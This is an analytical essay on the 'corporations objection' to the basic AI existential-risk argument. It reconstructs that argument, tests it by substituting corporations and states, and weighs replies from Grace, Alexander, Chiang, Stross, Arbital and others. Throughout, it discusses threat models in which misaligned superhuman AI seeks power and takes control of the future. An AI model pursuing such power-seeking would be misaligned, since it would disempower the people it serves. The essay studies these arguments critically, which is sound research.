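# The corporations objection: does the basic argument for AI risk prove too much?

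## The basic argument for AI risk, and the same argument about corporations

The corporations objection is a criticism of the best-known argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The argument is, roughly, that AI systems more capable than people will pursue goals of their own, that those goals will probably be terrible for people, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. According to the objection, nearly all of this is also true of corporations. They can do more than any single person and they pursue goals that differ from what most people want, yet hardly anyone considers them an existential risk.

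Writers had compared corporations to AI for years before Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, restated the argument for AI risk line by line with corporations in place of AI. Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. The post lists sixteen gaps in the case for existential risk. The first fifteen each concern a step of the argument, and the last, about corporations, is the only one against the argument as a whole.

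### The basic argument

Grace reconstructed the outline from conversations with people who work on AI risk and from some reading, so no single author is responsible for its wording. It concerns "superhuman" systems, which Grace defines in the post's first note as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Other authors often use the term for far more powerful systems.

Step I is that if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed, meaning it will tend to bring about a certain outcome across a range of circumstances. Goal-directed systems are economically attractive because a customer can give one an objective and leave the planning to it, whereas other systems would need a person to work out each step. Machine learning, which shapes a system by automatic adjustment rather than explicit design, may also produce goal-directed systems even when nobody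 intends to build one.

The remaining reason comes from what philosophers call coherence arguments. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. Its preferences run in a circle, and it could pay for one swap after another and end up holding the fruit it began with. Such a system has a reason to straighten out its preferences, so a little goal-directedness might grow into a lot. (Grace uses this very circle to show that the repair can fail: a system that decides to value oranges and pears equally is exactly as muddled as before.)

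Step II is that the outcomes these systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. This is a stronger claim than misalignment, which means only that the systems' goals differ from what humans want. The outline supports it with two ideas. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources, power and survival. Grace's illustration is a person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world full of red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, the two are in conflict over energy. The fragility of value is an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk. It holds that if a description of what humans value leaves out one component, the future that best fits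 the description may be worthless. Without boredom, for instance, the ideal future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever.

The outline gives two more reasons for step II. First, it is easy to find goals that are useful for a time but eventually disastrous. An AI whose only objective is to maximize a company's revenue might benefit the company until it had gathered enough influence to do harm openly. Second, even if somebody found a good goal, nobody knows how to give it to a powerful system, and there are theoretical grounds to expect machine learning to produce systems with goals other than the ones they were trained towards.

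Step III is that if most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because a realistic number of them could take control of it. They might do so quickly, through extraordinary technology or strategy, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Or they might do so slowly, by accumulating power and resources more easily than people can. The argument works if either route is possible.

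### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also prove something we know to be false. The textbook example dates from the eleventh century. Anselm of Canterbury defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. He reasoned that a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind, so God must exist in reality. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of an island than which no greater island can be conceived, though nobody believes such an island exists.

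Gaunilo's reply works only if two conditions hold. First, the island has to satisfy Anselm's premises as well as God does. Anselm's defenders usually dispute this. They say that one more palm tree or beach always makes an island better, so "the greatest conceivable island" describes nothing, whereas greatness in a being might have a maximum. Second, the conclusion about the island has to be false. If both conditions hold, Anselm's proof has a fault, but the reply doesn't show where, and philosophers have been proposing different places for more than nine hundred years.

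Grace's objection has the same form as the objection to Anselm, but it is less decisive. Anselm offered a strict proof, while the basic argument uses "likely" and "probably", so it can survive an exception. A defender could say that we were lucky with corporations. But that reply is weak unless the defender can explain what the luck consisted of, because otherwise we might be lucky with AI too.

The second condition is shakier. Grace writes of the trouble corporations cause that "we do not generally consider such issues existentially deadly", which is a report of what people think. The conclusion of the corporate argument is about the future, so it could still turn out to be true. The objection therefore relies on a widespread and fairly confident opinion that the conclusion is false, whereas Gaunilo could use a conclusion that was plainly false.

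### Corporations in the place of AI

After the substitution, step I becomes the claim that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. The economic reason for this still applies in full. The coherence reason applies with less force, since a company whose departments work against each other loses money and its managers have a motive to fix this. The machine learning reason has no counterpart, because nobody makes a corporation by training it. Grace grants that a couple of pieces of the argument do not carry over but says they do not seem integral, which is clearly right for this piece. The reasons under step I were meant to predict what machines that did not yet exist when Grace wrote would be like, whereas corporations already exist and we can observe whether they are goal-directed. They keep raising revenue and entering markets as their staff, chief executives and products change,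 which is the sort of steadiness the definition requires.

The corporate version uses the word "superhuman" only in the second of its three steps, as if ordinary companies qualified. Large ones do, by the definition in Grace's note. An earlier part of the post points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist, did not shorten it to an afternoon. A government ran that project, but any organisation of that size can do far more than any genius, and therefore more than a machine that is only somewhat better than a genius. On the basic argument's own terms, then, a large corporation exceeds the threshold for "superhuman" by more than the AI systems the argument was written about.

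Step II needs surprisingly little rewriting. Its example of a bad but profitable goal was already company revenue, so Grace only has to remove the AI. Instrumental convergence also applies to corporations. A shoe manufacturer and a cement manufacturer make different products, but both have reason to seek capital, energy and friendly legislators. The fragility argument applies too, because a measure such as profit leaves out much more of what people value than just boredom.

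The difficulty of giving a system the goal one intends carries over only partly to corporations. Grace keeps the claim that we know of no procedure for giving a corporation specific goals. That is slightly overstated, since founders write charters and boards tie pay to targets, although managers still drift towards goals of their own. The theoretical expectation about machine learning has to be dropped, and here it is less obvious that the argument loses nothing integral. In the AI version, that expectation suggests that a system's goals could be almost anything, or "randomly aberrant" in Grace's phrase. Corporate goals are not random in this way, because people choose them and most companies survive by selling things that other people want. A defender of the basic argument could reasonably say that this is the whole difference between the two cases.

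The outline presents the problem with machine learning as an additional one, which would arise even if humanity had found acceptable goals. Someone who relies on this problem to distinguish AI from corporations avoids the parallel, but concedes that the two more famous ideas, instrumental convergence and fragile value, do not establish much without it. Anyone who thinks those two ideas are enough to make AI goals deadly has to explain why they are not enough to make corporate goals deadly too.

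Step III, with both its routes, can also be applied to corporations. It is hard to picture a corporation rapidly destroying humanity through an intelligence explosion, but the slow route is easy to picture, and the argument needs only one route. However, in the outline, power will flow to AI systems because of their "far greater intelligence", while a system needs to be only somewhat more capable than the best human to count as superhuman. Corporations plainly meet that definition, but it is much more doubtful that they have far greater intelligence, and someone who wants to distinguish AI from corporations could start there.

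### The replies Grace foresaw

Grace expects readers to object that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them somewhat, or that corporations are not smart enough or not coherent enough to destroy the world. Grace does not dispute these points, but replies that the original argument must then mention these features, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Each addition to the argument makes it harder to establish. If corporations are harmless because they are not smart enough, then the threshold for danger must be somewhere above the capability of the largest companies, not merely "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". The argument then gives no reason to fear an AI system below that threshold.

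A similar point applies to coherence. Earlier in the post, Grace distinguishes ordinary goal-directedness from utility maximization, which means always choosing whatever scores highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes. A true maximizer has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which for many goals means everything, and this is why so many goals are deadly in step II. No physical system is a true maximizer, because the computation is intractable. Real systems lie on a spectrum of coherence, with thermostats at the bottom and humans some way up. If corporations are safe because they are too low on this spectrum, a defender of the argument has to show that AI systems will be higher, and the reasons under step I show only some pressure in that direction. Grace is not sure the market pushes very far, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the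 company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

The reply that corporations are made up of humans needs a different kind of premise, that AI systems will not depend on people's cooperation as companies do. The outline contains nothing relevant to this premise, which is about how societies will use AI and can't be settled by facts about intelligence.

For each gap, Grace describes the world we should expect if the gap matters. For corporations, that is "something like the current world". In that world, large and powerful systems clearly pursue goals and do things far beyond any individual. People understand those goals only vaguely, and the goals differ from humanity's but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the systems exist. The systems seek power, which causes problems that people and their organisations manage to keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'".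 After listing sixteen gaps, Grace concludes that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Later versions

Grace has since repeated the objection in a softer form. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, note that the same reasoning seems to cover corporations and other groups of people, and ask for an account of why such groups do not threaten humanity's existence. A good explanation would answer this version of the objection. Grace and Young also use companies differently in the same list. They observe that people avoid being overpowered by companies more competent than they are, and suggest that people might manage AI in the same way, by tracking which systems are trustworthy and making them compete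 for users. This is an argument from analogy, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles companies. The objection that the basic argument proves too much is a weaker claim. It could be entirely correct and AI could still kill everyone, because a flaw in the reasoning does not show that the conclusion is false.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, written primarily by Grace, restates the argument more fully and tightens some of the wording. A superhuman system must now match or surpass every human at nearly all tasks, and surpass them by a wide margin at some. This standard is harder for a corporation to meet, although one with money can hire the people it lacks. "Goal-directed" now explicitly covers creatures with inconsistent preferences, including humans, so a defender of the argument can no longer exclude corporations at step I merely by pointing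 out that their preferences are inconsistent.

The restatement also adds the assumption that nobody takes further special action against the danger, since the argument is meant to help people decide whether to act. Legislatures and courts have long restrained corporations, but seldom as special action against human extinction. Those restraints were the ordinary business of government, some of which would apply to AI systems by default. The assumption therefore does not require comparing AI with a corporation that faces no competition law and no regulator. The corporations objection remains in the revision as the last of seven counterarguments, and AI Impacts calls the argument itself "suggestive but not watertight".

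A defender of the basic argument can answer in one of three ways. The boldest is to accept the conclusion about corporations, or to widen it. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and says we should expect the largest risks from the most powerful organisations. The second is to deny that corporations have the capability step III requires, because many people working together do not form a mind far more capable than their own. The third is to grant the capability but deny that corporations are free to pursue bad goals to the end, since they depend on workers, customers and governments who can refuse to cooperate. A defender might also say that corporate goals are milder than an AI's would be, but this is much the same as the third reply, because workers, customers and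 governments keep those goals mild.

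## The view that corporations and states are already the danger

Several writers had accepted something close to the conclusion about corporations years before Grace wrote. Accepting it sounds like a desperate way to answer Grace, but these writers had their own reasons and were not testing an argument about AI. Most of them thought that people who worried about future machines were overlooking companies, markets and governments that already behaved in the same way.

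### Machines made of people

Some futurists expect a Singularity, a moment at which technology outruns human understanding and control. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that it had already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. It brought with it "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control", by which Shalizi meant markets and modern bureaucracies, public or private. In Shalizi's account, these systems keep drawing more of the world into themselves and treat even the people who make them up as disposable.

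Shalizi called this tendency a "drive" rather than a purpose, because the systems calculate constantly but aren't intelligent in the way people are. This distinction matters less to the basic argument than it seems to, since a system can be goal-directed in Grace's sense without intending anything. But a company fits that description much better than a market does, because what a market produces depends on who is buying.

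The science fiction writer Charles Stross made the argument about companies only. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called them "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when British law first let anyone register a company for a fee. The talk borrows the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that would turn everything, including people, into paperclips because that is its only goal. In Stross's view, Elon Musk fears such a machine but already runs several, since Tesla maximizes batteries and SpaceX maximizes payload in orbit. Stross argues that, whatever their overt goals, all companies share the instrumental goal of revenue, which they need as mammals need air. A company without revenue goes bankrupt or a bigger one takes it over. This argument applied instrumental convergence to corporations five years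 before Grace did.

Sometimes the easiest way for a company to get revenue is to change the rules. Stross's example is the car industry, which needs fuel, roads and laws against jaywalking, and does better when buses and trams do worse. Regulators are supposed to prevent the worst of this, and Stross grants that they made cars much safer. But they often come from the industry they regulate, and they are slow. European rules on website cookies arrived in 2011, when companies already had plenty of other ways to track people.

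In the same month, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, used the comparison to explain why people fear AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, starts from Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea, but he argues that corporations behave the same way. The people in charge of them are presumably capable of asking the question, but capitalism does not reward them for it and teaches them to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Chiang thinks technologists find the strawberry story plausible because they work inside such organizations, and that what they imagine as superintelligence is "no-holds-barred capitalism".

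The computer scientist Danny Hillis argued in *Emergences* (2019) that nobody controls corporations and nation states, and that they have developed goals that belong neither to their founders nor to their owners, employees or customers. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), makes a similar point as a design problem. If engineers built an AI out of people, each doing part of a task as members of organizations already do, would it be any less likely to develop goals far from the engineers' own?

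Hillis cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, to show that individuals cannot control such an organization. In his version, a controller must have as many possible states as the thing it controls. But the law concerns only the disturbances a controller has to counter to keep a particular outcome steady, so it proves less than Hillis wants. Steering Google in every detail would take enormous variety, but a court that only wants to fine it or break it up needs far less. Hillis is more convincing about staff. Employees could once ignore a senseless or unkind company policy, but now the policy is often built into the software, so they couldn't help even if they wanted to.

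The views of Chiang, Stross and Hillis count more against Grace's objection than for it, though they may appear to support it. If these writers are entirely right, the basic argument's conclusion about corporations is true, so corporations are not a counterexample to the argument.

These writers accept that corporations are goal-directed and that their goals conflict with ours, but the futures they describe are far less bad than an empty universe. Salon gave Chiang's essay an apocalyptic headline, *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), but the essay ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it. The worst figure in Stross's talk is the one and a quarter million people who die in road accidents each year, which is appalling but amounts to about one person in six thousand. Hillis told the other participants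 in the discussion that the situation was not "necessarily horrifying", since people still have some influence. Grace thinks roughly this combination of views is reasonable, and the basic argument is supposed to rule it out.

Chiang and Grace treat the pursuit of market share differently. Chiang describes a startup that would like to destroy every competitor. Earlier in the post, Grace imagines AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share within broad legality. In that scenario, people buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but murdering everyone never looks like the best way to sell more.

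Social scientists who have taken up Shalizi's view now apply it to AI itself. They think treating large language models as agents in the making is a category error. In their view, a model is a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy. It connects its users with the people who wrote its training data, and like all such systems, it has to summarize drastically to do so. Such summaries can cause harm that no person or machine intended. When Chicago's grain merchants sorted wheat into a few standard grades in the nineteenth century, buyers no longer had to inspect it, but the owners of grain elevators could mix good wheat into bad until the mixture barely met the higher grade, and the farmers lost out. Someone who holds this view can accept Grace's substitution and reject step I for both AI and corporations. As before, though, denying that a system has intentions does not settle the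 matter.

### Three morals from one comparison

People who compare corporations to misaligned superhuman AI draw three different conclusions, often depending on their politics. Some think that corporations threaten human values in the way AI would, and that societies must restrict them much more tightly or even abolish them. Others point to two centuries of growing wealth and well-being, with side effects they consider minor, and conclude that if this is what misaligned superhuman systems do, AI is nothing to worry about. Others think societies have learnt to control corporations fairly well and should study how, because the methods might work on AI.

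Chiang, Stross and Hillis all want corporations curbed. Hillis suggests that people who want to write laws of robotics for hypothetical machines should first write some for corporations. He says this "ought to be an easier job" and would be useful immediately.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the same discussion, replied to Hillis. Gopnik agreed that corporations and states are superhuman agents, and credited the Cambridge scholar David Runciman with the idea that they date from industrialization. But Gopnik argued that in the period when they appeared, people on average got much better at achieving their own goals. They became healthier, had fewer accidents and were less likely to be killed by lightning. Someone watching these entities arrive might have predicted that people would do worse, and a person who had grazed sheep on common land would have been right to predict that.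 Gopnik saw no reason in principle why corporations' goals had to be misaligned.

Hillis replied that the issue was the balance of power, which technology might now be tipping towards large corporations. This reply is fair but hard to test, because nobody can say how much of the improvement corporations caused. Sewers and vaccination, for example, greatly improved health, and governments were responsible for much of both.

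Gopnik's answer is the closest precursor to Grace's objection, but Grace uses the record only against the basic argument, not as evidence that AI will be harmless.

### Whether the likeness proves anything

This difference determines whether the best-known criticism of the comparison applies to Grace. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made that criticism in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to Chiang published on the blog Slate Star Codex in January 2018. Alexander agrees that the likeness is real. Evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and a future AI would be one more optimizer that isn't human. But he doesn't see how the likeness could show that fear of AI is absurd. He compares that inference to arguing that, because fusion power plants would resemble stars, stars are the real fusion plants and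 there will never be fusion power.

Alexander also objects to Chiang's amateur psychology. Chiang suggests that Silicon Valley fears AI because it sees its own behavior in AI, but the theory that AI is dangerous came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later. Several of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang's essay was about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang does write that the fears, though genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and to that extent Alexander has read it correctly. Chiang argues for this directly in only one sentence, to the effect that superintelligence is such a vague notion that it could take almost any form.

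None of this undermines Grace's argument, as Alexander's own example shows. Suppose someone argued that we should never build a fusion plant because anything that fuses hydrogen will soon blow itself to pieces. Pointing to the Sun would answer this argument by showing that it relies on a false generalization, even though it would not show that fusion plants are safe. Grace uses corporations in the same way. Alexander's reply would apply if Grace predicted that a world with superhuman AI will resemble the current one, but Grace does not.

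If anything, Alexander's post makes the objection harder to avoid. Alexander explains that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, since it consists of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligent AI, he argues, would probably be in a similar position. Anyone who accepts this account of Facebook has accepted most of step II for corporations, and still has to explain why Facebook will not destroy us.

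### Whether the conclusion is false

Some people do think corporations could cause a catastrophe. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Grace's post, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, guessed that people who are especially frightened of AI might find Grace's description of the corporate world nearly as frightening. Hillebrandt, in *Corporate Global Catastrophic Risks (C-GCRs)*, argues at length that if corporations grow exponentially more powerful, and the harm they do to outsiders grows with them, that harm must eventually reach the scale of a global catastrophe. Hillebrandt treats the dangers of new technology as partly a corporate risk and proposes breaking up the biggest companies and taxing them more heavily. The argument depends on the exponential growth continuing, and individual companies don't last long enough to sustain it. By Stross's figures,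 the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms has fallen from sixty years in the 1950s to less than twenty now.

Governments support this view better than corporations do. The reply to Grace that proposes governments as the comparison relies mainly on nuclear weapons. Powerful states have built large stockpiles and seem to have come close to using them several times. Corporations have no such weapons, but that may tell us little about them, because no government would let a corporation keep an arsenal, and some corporations might well keep one if they could. Governments may also hold back any company that threatens to become a rival. The corporate record therefore shows how companies behave under the supervision of more powerful organisations. The reply describes a second Earth with no organisation larger than a family, whose people ask us whether forming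 larger ones would be dangerous. Our answer should cover governments as well as companies.

A reader of that reply objected that governments answer to their citizens, whereas corporations answer to their stakeholders. If anything, this makes the nuclear case worse, because states whose job is to protect their citizens built the weapons anyway. Each did so largely because others had them or might get them. That is a conflict over means between parties whose final goals could coexist, as instrumental convergence predicts. The basic argument describes something slightly different, because step II concerns systems that get what they aim for, while a nuclear war would be a disaster that neither side wanted and would probably leave survivors.

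The East India Company was a corporation that did acquire the means of a state. Hillis had said in the discussion that corporations could not get very big before information technology because they couldn't hold together, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked him about the Company. Hillis thought it had been less tightly coordinated than a modern firm. Brooks later pointed out that it had its own information technology in its clerks, whose schooling made them write and calculate alike, so that any of them could replace any other.

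Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with some forts. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces, home to tens of millions of people. A famine struck in 1769 and 1770. Estimates of the death toll range from about one million to ten million, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Hastings also reported that the Company's net tax revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers.

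The British state took over the East India Company in stages. The Company ran out of cash in 1772, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed an act in 1773 to regulate it. A government board began to supervise the Company's rule in India in 1784. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its commercial business under an act of 1833. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown, and the Company was dissolved in 1874.

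People in Bengal, then, lived through the slow route of step III. A corporation gained power and resources until it controlled their future, and it kept collecting revenue while they starved. A century after Plassey, the more powerful British state ended the Company's rule and kept India for itself. The case is evidence against the view that corporations' goals are mild by nature. It is much weaker evidence that corporations could ruin the whole future, because the Company never came close to overpowering the British state, and a business that depends on tax revenue needs its taxpayers alive.

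The remaining reason to call the conclusion false is that corporations have existed for a long time and we are still here. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that since 1844 corporations had a constant 0.4 per cent chance each year of ruining the future. The probability of getting through the 182 years to 2026 would be 0.996 to the power of 182, or about 48 per cent, so our survival would be no surprise. Yet at the same yearly risk, the probability that corporations would ruin the future over the next five hundred years would be about 87 per cent. Our survival is much better evidence against a large yearly risk. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of lasting this long would be less than one in ten thousand.

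Even that calculation needs care, because nobody would be left to consult the record if it had ended in extinction. It also assumes that the risk stays the same as corporations grow, and Hillis noted in 2019 that the first two trillion-dollar companies had only just appeared. The basic argument includes no date for the bad future, so no number of years without a catastrophe can refute its corporate version outright. Confidence that corporations will not ruin the future therefore has to come from knowing what limits them.

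## The reply that corporations cannot outgrow humanity

Large companies count as superhuman by Grace's definition because they can do more than any one person. But because they consist of people, they are far better than one person at some tasks and hardly better at others. If taking over the world depends mostly on tasks at which a company is no better than its best employee, step III is false for corporations but could still be true for AI.

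### What extra people can and cannot do

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI safety, sorts tasks by whether many people can work on them at once. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because each engineer can work on a part. The board game Go can't be divided up this way. If a company the size of Microsoft had needed to play Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player and would have lost to the world champion. According to the entry, corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners. Companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would, and sometimes worse ones than their chief executive would.

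Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than any human can. AISafety.info, an introductory website, places corporations closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group. Corporations fall far short of the other two kinds. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity. By Bostrom's standards, no corporation is a superintelligence. Grace's threshold is much lower, so this doesn't refute the objection, but it suggests that many people who find step III convincing are picturing something much more capable than the argument describes.

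Companies can finish large jobs quickly by hiring more people. This raises their throughput, the amount of work they complete in a month, but doesn't shorten their latency, the time they take to respond to a single event. Ten people can add up a long list of numbers ten times as fast as one person by taking a tenth of the list each, but they can't divide up a simulation in which each second depends on the one before. Companies' slow responses are part of the reason governments can usually catch up with them, even though governments are slow too. An AI system could have high throughput and also react faster than any person.

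A company also cannot redesign its employees' brains. Arbital adds that companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. This is weak evidence, since companies spend heavily on training and software, though neither changes the brains themselves. An AI might rewrite the algorithms it runs on. It might also enlarge a single mind or run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, whereas a company has to hire another person to do more thinking and explain everything in words.

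### Kasparov against the world

People who make this reply often cite a 1999 chess game. Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world, played White over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on Black's moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and four young experts recommended moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The crowd played much better than its loss suggests. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. On move 10 the crowd played a move never seen in a recorded game, which Irina Krush, one of the four experts, had discovered at fifteen. Krush then kept a running record of everyone's analysis, and the voters followed her advice on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Computer analysis has since shown that the position was a draw until the crowd's 54th move. Kasparov admitted to reading the crowd's public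 discussions during the game. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten another online crowd, so good organisation seems to have made a large difference.

Even so, fifty thousand people with good organisation only came close to the best individual, which is enough to support the reply. The group also failed to recognise a better move when one was suggested. Krush recommended the losing move and the voters chose it, although another of the experts, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw.

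### Choosing the best of many ideas

Even a group that always recognises its best idea gains surprisingly little from extra members. Suppose each person offers one idea, whose quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The expected quality of the best of *n* ideas is then 100 + 20*e*, where *e* is the expected largest value among *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

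| People | *e* | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 | 228 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the next ninety add only 19. A video that popularised this model gives lower figures, about 107, 125 and 135 for 2, 100 and 1,000 people. Those fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but the returns diminish in the same way. A single mind whose average idea scored 165 would match a thousand people, but a corporation cannot produce such a mind by hiring more people.

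The model overestimates companies in one way, because people with the same schooling tend to have the same ideas. But it also underestimates them, because it treats each idea as a separate attempt. People improve each other's ideas, and most science and engineering depends on that.

Another limit is that a company can only adopt strategies that the people in charge can see are good. When the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, a commentator thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but the move did much to win the game. A committee of Go players would almost certainly have rejected it. This limit matters much less where answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

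### Why firms stop growing

Economists have an explanation for why no company has absorbed the whole economy. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market. Thirty years later Oliver Williamson argued that one reason the internal costs rise is that instructions lose something at every level of management. Suppose each manager supervises seven people and nine-tenths of what top management intends survives each step down. In a firm of nearly a million people, instructions take seven steps to reach the bottom, where only 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, of the intention is left. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, roughly one in every four thousand people in the world.

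Companies don't last long either. In 2015, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that about half disappear within a decade, whatever their age. At that rate, only one in a thousand would last a century. But many disappear by merging, so their power passes to another company.

These limits can change. Coase thought that inventions like the telephone, which make it cheaper to organise people at a distance, tend to make firms larger, and Hillis's remark about information technology fits this. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* also stresses that states are far larger than companies, and China's government rules about a sixth of humanity. Anyone who relies on the small size of corporations therefore needs a different explanation for states. The obvious one is that so many people are difficult to coordinate.

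### The premise that Grace asked for

Arbital says that people who argue from corporations to superintelligence commit two fallacies, but only to the extent that the differences between corporations and AI matter to the question being discussed. The "noncentral fallacy" is to treat an atypical member of a category as typical, as when somebody dismisses Martin Luther King as a criminal because he broke the law in his protests. The "precedented therefore harmless" fallacy is to infer that something can't be very dangerous because people already live with something of the same general sort.

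Neither charge applies to Grace's main argument. Corporations fall in the category because the basic argument's threshold is so low. If companies are not typical of the systems its defenders had in mind, the defenders defined the category too broadly. Grace also never infers that AI is harmless. The charge about precedent comes closer to fitting Grace and Young's suggestion that people might manage AI as they manage companies.

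Grace had asked defenders to state what makes AI more dangerous than corporations, so Arbital's list of differences is more useful than its accusations. In October 2022, two defenders of the basic argument replied directly that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains a small part of humanity, so it could be dangerous only if its members coordinated extremely well. But they share only some of their goals, and coordinating takes a lot of effort. The two defenders did think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than progress in AI.

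They also restated the basic argument without Grace's threshold. In their version, people will keep building more capable AI because some things they want, such as an end to all disease, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder over time. An election, for example, is harder to win against an opponent who uses a powerful AI to place advertisements. Eventually people will want AI to do things that are harder than disempowering humanity, and systems that can do those things will also be able to disempower humanity. The argument doesn't apply to corporations, because nobody can keep making them more capable in the same way.

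So the reply gives Grace the missing premise, which is that AI, unlike corporations, will scale past humanity as a whole. I think this is the right premise to give.

The higher threshold makes the argument depend on a forecast about how far and how fast AI will improve. The argument's defenders must also accept that if people could ever combine into a company more capable than the rest of humanity, that company would be as dangerous as an AI unless somebody gave it the right goals.

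A reader of the reply objected that the capability needed to overpower humanity also rises. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could do the same with far fewer, yet no single soldier today can take over the world, because everyone else has modern weapons too. Grace makes the related point that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, not with people before those tools existed.

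Grace concedes in a note, though, that for some tasks being slightly better than the best human is enough to surpass humanity as a whole. Suppose that several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Human society can't solve a 10 either, so the first AI to solve one surpasses all of humanity at this task, even if it is only a little better than the best mathematician.

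### How fast AI is scaling

In 2022 Grace doubted that AI would improve quickly enough for the argument to work. AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop, but such loops can be slow, and technology has always helped to improve technology. Grace also argued that the danger depends on how much of the world's thinking AI does. Systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. If AI's share started tiny and took decades to become most of the total, people would get plenty of practice dealing with its attempts to gain power.

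There is now some evidence about the speed of the loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, which implies that the pace without that help would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

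The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, a doubling in about a year is much faster than the ordinary feedback between technologies that Grace had in mind, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

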